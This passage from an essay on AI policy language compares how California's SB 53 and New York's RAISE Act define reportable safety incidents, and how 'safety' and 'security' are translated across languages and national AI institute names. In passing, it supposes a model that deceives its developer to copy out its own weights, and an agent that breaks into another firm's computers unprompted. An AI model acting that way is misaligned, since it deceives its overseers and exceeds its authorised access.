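The result is different if a model tricks its developer and copies out its own weights. That could fall under the fourth kind of incident, which doesn't require an injury. The developer would have to report it in both states if the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Theft by a human could put the public in the same or greater danger without triggering any incident report.

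There is some logic to this, because a model that deceives its developer is evidence of a new problem that officials might not otherwise hear about, while companies and police have long dealt with thieves. But these reports are meant to alert the authorities to danger, and the danger after a theft is greatest before the thieves have used the model. The early New York bill was better on this point. It would have required the developer to report the theft within 72 hours if it clearly increased the risk of critical harm, when officials could still have warned hospitals.

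SB 53 defines "critical safety incident" a second time in a part that protects whistleblowers. Under this definition, weight theft counts if it results in death, injury, or damage to or loss of property. The definition helps decide which employees are protected but doesn't create a duty to report. The law covers staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so someone who guards weights against a purely financial loss may have a "safety" job under one part of SB 53 even though the theft isn't a "safety" incident under another. It isn't clear that copying weights is a loss of property, since the developer still has its own copy, and both states exclude a fall in the value of a company's shares.

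### Would cleaner terms help?

*For Policy's Sake*, by a lawyer who works on AI governance for a large European company, argues for separating the words "safety" and "security". Regulators often treat the two as one subject, the lawyer writes, which makes it harder to decide who is responsible for what. For instance, when testers attack a model to protect people, regulators may treat the work as purely a security exercise. The lawyer's proposal is mostly the target test.

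The state laws give this argument some support. Staff who discover a theft of weights usually work in security and will follow a procedure for security breaches. They might not think to check a law about "safety incidents", and in New York they would have only 72 hours to report the theft. The public could also misunderstand. A California State Senate press release on SB 53 gave "major cyber-attacks" as an example of a critical safety incident, so a reader would probably expect the theft of a frontier model to qualify.

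But the lawyer's list shows how hard it is to agree on the cleaner terms. It puts preventing jailbreaks under security, while the EU code puts robustness against jailbreaks under safety. It also describes Article 15 as the Act's core security obligations, but Article 15 requires accuracy too, and the lawyer's first example of a safety problem is an inaccurate medical system. A legislator who adopted this scheme would have to rewrite rules that companies already follow, and some engineers would still object.

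Lawyers usually reply that a defined term doesn't have to match ordinary use. The RAISE Act, for example, defines "person" to include companies and partnerships, and nobody objects. Anyone with a duty under the law is expected to read the definitions. On this view, legislators could have called the four events "Category 1 incidents" without changing anyone's duties.

New York's experience supports the reply. The amendment kept the word "safety", yet a theft that caused no death or bodily injury went from possibly reportable to not reportable. Deleting the words about death and bodily injury from the first item of the final text would have restored the lost duty, but changing "safety" to "security" wouldn't have. The conditions attached to each event are a better guide than the category's name to whether a law covers stolen weights, misuse or a runaway agent.

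SB 53 doesn't define "cyberattack" or "loss of control", so a court would probably begin with their ordinary or technical meanings. If a cyberattack has to be malicious, as Bengio and colleagues define it, an agent's unprompted break-in might not be one. Whether that part of the law covered a catastrophe would then depend on the choice of word. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year, but not the definition of "critical safety incident".

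## Languages with one word for both, and the names of national institutes

A judge applying the EU AI Act can consult 24 equally valid language versions, and several of those languages have a single everyday word for "safety" and "security". Some English-speaking writers think their language is unusual in separating the two. *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security*, which the Center for AI Policy published the week UK AISI changed its name, described English as "one of the few languages" that do so. It gave Chinese as an example of a language that doesn't, because *anquan* covers both.

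### Is English unusual?

Chinese has one main word for both safety and security, but English is not unusual in having two. German (*Sicherheit*), Spanish (*seguridad*), Italian (*sicurezza*), Swedish (*säkerhet*) and Russian (*bezopasnost*) also have one main word. A German speaker uses *Sicherheit* for what both a seat belt and a bank guard provide. But Vietnamese has *an toàn* for safety and *an ninh* for security, Indonesian has *keselamatan* and *keamanan*, and Hebrew has *betichut* and *bitachon*. French, Turkish, Japanese and Korean also have at least two words each. A dozen languages are too few to estimate a proportion, but the claim that few languages make the distinction is clearly too strong. It probably seems plausible because English-speaking writers on AI mostly compare their language with Chinese and the larger European languages.

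Languages that have two words don't always divide the meanings as English does. Turkish pilots use *emniyet* for flight safety, but people also call the national police *Emniyet*.

Korean has *anjeon* for safety, *boan* for protecting information and computer systems, and *anbo* for national security. "AI security" in English can mean either of the last two, but a Korean official has to say which. Japanese speakers can make the same distinction with *sekyuriti*, borrowed from English, and *anzen hosho*, the term for national security. The ambiguity of the English term caused confusion after Britain renamed its institute.

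People whose language has one word for both safety and security can still mark the difference when it matters to them, usually by adding to the word or replacing part of it. Aviation is a good example, because every country with an airport has to deal with both engine failures and hijackings.

| Language | Everyday word | Aviation safety | Aviation security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | *anquan* | *hangkong anquan* | *hangkong anbao* |
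| German | *Sicherheit* | *Flugsicherheit* | *Luftsicherheit* |
| Spanish | *seguridad* | *seguridad operacional* | *seguridad de la aviación* |
| Swedish | *säkerhet* | *flygsäkerhet* | *luftfartsskydd* |

The German terms mean roughly "flight safety" and "air safety", so a speaker has to know the convention to tell which one concerns hijackings. Germany's *Luftsicherheitsgesetz* follows this convention and deals with hijacking, sabotage and terrorist attacks. The Swedish term for security uses *skydd* ("protection") instead of *säkerhet*. In the nuclear industry, Spanish and Russian speakers add the word "physical" to distinguish security from safety.

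Industries took years to settle these terms, and AI has none as firm yet. The obvious compounds, *KI-Sicherheit* in German and *rengong zhineng anquan* in Chinese, are as ambiguous as *Sicherheit* and *anquan* themselves. A writer can narrow them by specifying functional safety or information security, but this works only for harms that an existing specialism covers. There is no established compound for help with a weapon (case b) or for an agent that breaks into another firm's computers (case d). The 2026 proposal *Not All Anquan Is the Same* is an attempt to deal with such gaps in Chinese.

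### *Sûreté* and *sécurité*

French has two words that resemble "safety" and "security", but both come from the Latin *securitas*, and different French industries use them in opposite ways.

In the IAEA's French, *sûreté nucléaire* means nuclear safety and *sécurité nucléaire* means nuclear security. In French aviation law, the meanings are reversed. The French name of the EU's aviation safety agency uses *sécurité aérienne*, and the French text of the 2008 EU regulation on protecting civil aviation from unlawful interference uses *sûreté*. *Sûreté* therefore covers both a failed cooling pump and a hijacking, while *sécurité* covers both a failed aircraft engine and the theft of a radioactive source.

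France's environmental code uses a third arrangement, in which *sécurité nucléaire* covers *sûreté*, radiation protection, the prevention of malicious acts, and civil protection after an accident. A French nuclear lawyer and a French-speaking IAEA official can therefore use both words when discussing the same power station and disagree about whether *sécurité* includes *sûreté*.

French writing on AI also uses both words for "safety". Bengio's *Rapport international sur la sûreté de l'IA* (2025), the French summary of the first full *International AI Safety Report*, has *sûreté* in its title and *sécurité* in its running header. METR hosts a French safety and security framework that refers to "Rapports de Sécurité et de Sûreté des Modèles". The matching English phrase in the EU code is "Safety and Security Model Report". If the writer kept the English order, *sécurité* there means safety,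 as it does in aviation. The title of Bengio's report instead uses *sûreté* for safety, as nuclear engineers do.

A reader loses little when both words appear together, whichever way round the writer meant them, but one word alone can be ambiguous. If a French official writes that a company has a duty of *sûreté*, the nuclear convention requires the company to guard against wrong drug doses (case a), while the aviation convention requires it to guard against people who steal the weights (case c). The official can avoid this ambiguity by defining the term, but only if she knows that the other convention exists.

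### One UN title in six languages

The General Assembly's 2024 resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI exists in all six of the UN's official languages. Translators rendered the three adjectives in the five languages other than English as follows.

| Language | "Safe" | "Secure" | "Trustworthy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | *ma'muna* (safe) | *mu'ammana* (secured) | *mawthuqa* (trusted) |
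| Chinese | *anquan* (safe or secure) | *kekao* (reliable) | *zhide xinlai* (worthy of trust) |
| French (draft) | *sûrs* (safe) | *sécurisés* (secured) | *dignes de confiance* (worthy of trust) |
| Russian | *bezopasnykh* (safe or secure) | *zashchishchennykh* (protected) | *nadezhnykh* (reliable) |
| Spanish | *seguros* (safe or secure) | no separate word | *fiables* (reliable or trustworthy) |

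The Chinese text of the UN General Assembly's resolution uses *anquan* for "safe" and *kekao* ("reliable") for "secure". The resolution then lists the qualities of such systems, including "reliable", which the Chinese text also translates as *kekao*, so it names reliability as a quality of reliable systems. The Chinese text keeps some of the idea of protection against attack in a later paragraph, where the Assembly asks governments to invest in safeguards, including physical security and the security of AI systems. It uses *anquan* for "security" in both phrases.

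The UN General Assembly's Spanish text uses only two adjectives, *seguros y fiables*. *Seguros* can mean both "safe" and "secure", while *fiables* translates both "trustworthy" in the title and "reliable" in the list. German isn't an official UN language, but the UN General Assembly's German text also uses two adjectives, *sicher* and *vertrauenswürdig*, with a separate word, *verlässlich*, for "reliable".

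Where the resolution encourages users to report AI incidents, the Chinese and Spanish texts use plain words for "incidents", but the German uses *Sicherheitsvorfälle*, which in computing usually means security incidents. A German reader might reasonably think of hackers and leaked passwords, not of a chatbot that told a patient the wrong dose.

Translators could keep "safe" and "secure" distinct even in languages with one word for safety and security. Russian uses *bezopasnost* for both, but the UN General Assembly's Russian text keeps three adjectives by using "protected" for "secure". The Assembly's French draft similarly uses *sécurisés*, which suggests that somebody has taken steps to make the system secure. In its Arabic text, the words for "safe" and "secure" share a root, much like "safe" and "safeguarded" in English. The Arabic guidelines on secure AI development from the British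 and American cyber agencies, NCSC and CISA (2024), instead translate "secure" as *amin*, a common word for both safe and secure. An Arabic speaker who searched for the UN's term would miss these guidelines.

None of this seems to have changed the resolution's effect. The General Assembly defined the English phrase only as a whole, so a Spanish-speaking government missed no duty by not seeing a separate word for "secure". The Spanish title would have been a serious problem if the drafters had attached different duties to "safe" and "secure".

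### The Japanese version of the Hiroshima phrase

The G7's Hiroshima process uses the same English phrase, and Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications also uses it for the aim of the group of countries that supports the process. In the Japanese outline of the group's 2026 action plan, the ministry writes *anzen, anshin de shinrai dekiru AI*. *Anzen* means safety and *shinrai dekiru* means trustworthy. *Anshin*, used where the English has "secure", means peace of mind.

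*Anzen, anshin* is a stock phrase in Japanese public life, so it sounds natural to a Japanese reader, but it changes the middle term from a property of the system into a feeling people have about it. A well-defended model that frightens the public would be secure but would not give people *anshin*.

Japanese officials could have used *sekyuriti* in the title but didn't, leaving out the idea of protection from attackers. The Russian title includes it because the everyday Russian noun covers both safety and security.

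### What *anquan* covers

Among officials who write in a language with one word for both safety and security, Chinese officials write the most about AI. Their main list of risks is in the *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)*, published on 9 September 2024 by the standards committee TC260, or National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity. The "safety" in the framework's title and the "security" in "Cybersecurity" are both *anquan* in Chinese.

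*AI Safety Governance Framework*, a guide by the consultancy Asia Growth Partners, describes the risks the committee covers. Some are inside the technology, such as bias, weak robustness, tampering, adversarial attacks, and flaws in training data, computing infrastructure and supply chains. Others come from using AI, and the committee sorts these into four domains: networks, the real world, people's thinking, and ethics.

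The scheme covers all five test cases. The wrong drug dose is an unreliable output, and the hiring tool is an instance of bias. Stolen weights come under theft and tampering, and help with a weapon comes under the misuse of technologies with both civilian and military uses. The framework mentions AI that escapes human control in its section on ethics. The scheme is wider than the British definition of 2023, which left the protection of AI systems themselves to "security". The Chinese committee did not need a second word, and the framework distinguishes harm from a system and harm to it only in the subheadings.

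The committee published version 2.0 in September 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, calls the committee China's most influential AI standards body and says the new version covers risks ranging from the content AI produces to the abuse of open-source models and loss of control. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, by a European project that follows Chinese standards, notes that version 2.0 organises its advice by stages in a system's life, from development to use, whereas version 1.0 had a list for each type of organisation. The framework is not binding. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, China's internet regulator has not rushed to write new binding rules and keeps its influence partly through the committee's annual updates.

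English readers rely on translators, who have to choose between "safety" and "security" each time. DigiChina's *Key Chinese Think Tank's "AI Security White Paper" (Excerpts)* (2019) used "security" throughout, even in a passage about Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics and the warnings of Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, which most English speakers would consider safety topics. The 2024 framework uses "safety" in English. Georgetown's CSET used "safety" when it translated the title of a standard for companies that offer generative AI, while the committee's own English title uses "security". Someone who read only the English titles could conclude that Chinese officials' concern had shifted from security to safety, even though the Chinese word had stayed the same.

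Some of what *anquan* covers doesn't fit well under either "safety" or "security". The generative AI standard names more than 30 risks. CSET points out that several, such as algorithmic bias, leaked personal information and copyright infringement, are familiar everywhere, while others concern how a model should answer questions about China's political system and history. The standard also requires companies to assess the security of their hardware supply chain. An English-speaking official would probably see consumer protection, censorship and system security as three separate subjects.

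### What the institutes call themselves

Governments that have set up AI institutes have had to choose one of these words in public, often in two languages at once.

| Country | Name in its own language | What it means | Name in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Institut canadien de la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle | Canadian institute for the *sécurité* of AI | Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute |
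| China | Zhongguo rengong zhineng fazhan yu anquan yanjiu wangluo | China AI development and *anquan* research network | China AI Safety and Development Association |
| France | Institut national pour l'évaluation et la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle | National institute for the evaluation and *sécurité* of AI | National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security |
| Japan | AI Sefuti Insutityuto | The English words in Japanese script | AI Safety Institute |
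| South Korea | Ingong jineung anjeon yeonguso | AI *anjeon* research institute | AI Safety Institute |

Canada and France both use the word *sécurité* in their institutes' French names, but it is translated differently in English. Canada's institute opened in November 2024 with CA$50 million over five years, according to Wikipedia's *Artificial intelligence safety institute*. Its English and French names are equally official, so the Canadian government in effect treats *sécurité* as the French for "safety". France created its institute, INESIA, on 31 January 2025, two weeks before Britain renamed its own. Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle's *Faire de France une puissance de l'IA* (2025) presents INESIA as a way of building trust in AI.

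French officials could have chosen *sûreté* for INESIA's name. A proposal from the French think tank Institut Montaigne, *Pour une Autorité française de l'IA*, had used the phrase "Instituts de Sûreté de l'IA" for the British, American and Singaporean institutes. The government's choice of *sécurité* fits INESIA's membership, as one of its four member bodies is ANSSI, the national cyber-security agency. English versions of the name also emphasize security. LNE (2025), the national measurement laboratory and another member, calls it the "National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security" and says it is dedicated to national security and public trust. Campus France's *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs* (2025) uses the verb "secure", which makes INESIA sound as though it repairs systems as well as testing them.

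The Chinese name of China's body puts development before *anquan* and calls it a research network, while the English name puts safety first and calls it an association. "Development and *anquan*" is a familiar pair in Chinese policy, usually translated in official speeches as "development and security". To foreign readers, the English name makes the body look much like a counterpart of the other safety institutes, which is probably the intention. According to the Carnegie Endowment's study of the association (2025), it grew out of years of work by policy figures taking part in international discussion of frontier risks, among them the former diplomat Fu Ying and the computer scientist Andrew Yao. The same people were also dealing with domestic priorities, and the name in each language seems to suit its audience.

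Japan's institute avoided the problem by using the English word "safety", written in Japanese script, instead of the Japanese word *anzen*. This probably helped to signal that it was the counterpart of the British and American institutes founded a few months earlier. South Korea used the Korean word *anjeon*.

Other governments have kept the English word "safety" while Britain and the United States dropped it from the names of their institutes. India announced an AI safety institute in January 2025. Australia announced one that November, nine months after Britain renamed its own the AI Security Institute.

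### Can anyone translate the British change of name?

When the UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, reporters writing in German, Chinese or Spanish had trouble translating the new name, because each language uses one word for both safety and security. In German, both names become an institute for *KI-Sicherheit*. Reporters could leave the names in English or add an explanation, such as that the institute would concentrate on crime and national security. An explanation is longer but tells readers more than the English headline did, because they don't have to interpret "security" themselves.

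A French reporter could show the change by writing that the *Institut de sûreté de l'IA* had become the *Institut de sécurité de l'IA*. That works for readers used to the nuclear convention and the Institut Montaigne's phrase. To readers who work in aviation, it would suggest that the institute had shifted its focus from intruders to accidents, roughly the reverse of what Peter Kyle meant. Canada's official French already used *sécurité* for the "safety" in "safety institute", so the old and new British names would have the same translation there.

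Japanese is the simplest case, since *sefuti* can become *sekyuriti*. A reporter writing in Korean has to make a choice that the British government could leave open in English. Readers will expect *boan* to mean a body that protects computer systems and *anbo* to mean one that protects the nation. Kyle's examples of weapons and cyber-attacks point to *anbo*, but he also included fraud and child sexual abuse, which are crimes against individuals and fit neither word well.

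The American name is hard to translate for a different reason. Translators could render US CAISI's earlier name word for word, but its longer name now includes "Super Intelligence". The Commerce Department says the new term better captures what the technology can do. In most languages the literal equivalent describes a hypothetical machine far cleverer than people, so a translator who used it would tell readers that the United States has an office for testing such machines. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) explains the term in English as the president's preferred name for artificial intelligence, and translators will probably need to add the same note.

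The institutes' joint body now has a name that avoids both "safety" and "security". Ten members launched it as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, according to its *Mission statement* (2024). That name was already inexact, since only six of them had a safety institute, and the statement uses the phrase "government mandated offices" to include the rest.

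In December 2025 the network's members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). MLex reported the change under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025). The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, and adds that Britain has become the coordinator. It doesn't mention ease of translation, but "measurement", "evaluation" and "science" have plain equivalents in every member's language, and none of them implies a view about accidents, attackers or national defence. The members later met in Seoul to work on good practice in testing, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*.

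### Does a missing word change policy?

One view is that having a single word for safety and security affects policy, because officials who use the same word for accidents, attacks and threats to the state may hand all three to the same office and write rules that treat them alike. China offers the best evidence. A cybersecurity committee wrote the country's main list of AI risks, and companies have to deal with both biased and politically unwelcome outputs under the heading of *anquan*, the Chinese word for both safety and security. The Strategist, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's commentary site, argues that China's government defines AI safety in a way that puts the security of the regime above human wellbeing.

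That may be a fair criticism of the policy, but vocabulary is a poor explanation for it. People in Taiwan use the same word, *anquan*, for the same range of things, and Taiwan has no comparable rules on how a chatbot must discuss the government. A better explanation is that since 2014 China's leaders have deliberately extended "national security" to cover politics, culture, the economy and much else. They could have done the same in English, which has separate words for safety and security. Lutnick's complaint about censorship "under the guise of national security" was about American officials, who had both words.

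European languages with one word for both also count against the view. German speakers have distinguished flight safety from protection against hijackers for decades, with different rules for each. Legislators find terms for a distinction when they need one. In the German text of the EU AI Act, for example, Article 15 uses *Robustheit* for faults and *Cybersicherheit* for attackers. The British government, although English has both words, wrote one of the broadest definitions of AI safety and gave the whole subject to one institute.

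Canada is close to a controlled comparison, because its institute has one budget and one staff but has "safety" in its English name and *sécurité* in its French one. If the word in the name determined the work, the two names would imply different work for the same staff. Both names may be too vague to determine the work, though, in which case the comparison is better evidence about institute names than about languages.

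The case for an effect is stronger for people who work across languages. In December 2024 a group of Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Zhipu AI and Huawei, signed a pledge on *rengong zhineng anquan* and issued it in Chinese and English. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) cites the pledge as an example of "imagined convergence", in which foreigners see the English word "safety" and assume both sides mean the same thing. It quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who had written that China cares about the same safety risks "as us". In the same article, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment is more hopeful, arguing that the ambiguous Chinese term has started to cover international concerns, including existential risk.

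Both could be right. A broad word lets officials add new concerns without announcing a change of policy, so Chinese officials can add loss of control to the list while keeping political content on it. An English-speaking negotiator who sees loss of control on the list would be mistaken to assume that political content is no longer there.

A translator can't prevent this by choosing a better word. If a Chinese delegation proposes joint work on *anquan* and the interpreter renders it as "security", the British side may send someone from the National Cyber Security Centre. If the interpreter chooses "safety", it may send someone who studies misalignment. Either person could learn only at the first meeting that the Chinese side also wanted to discuss the other subject, and perhaps a third.
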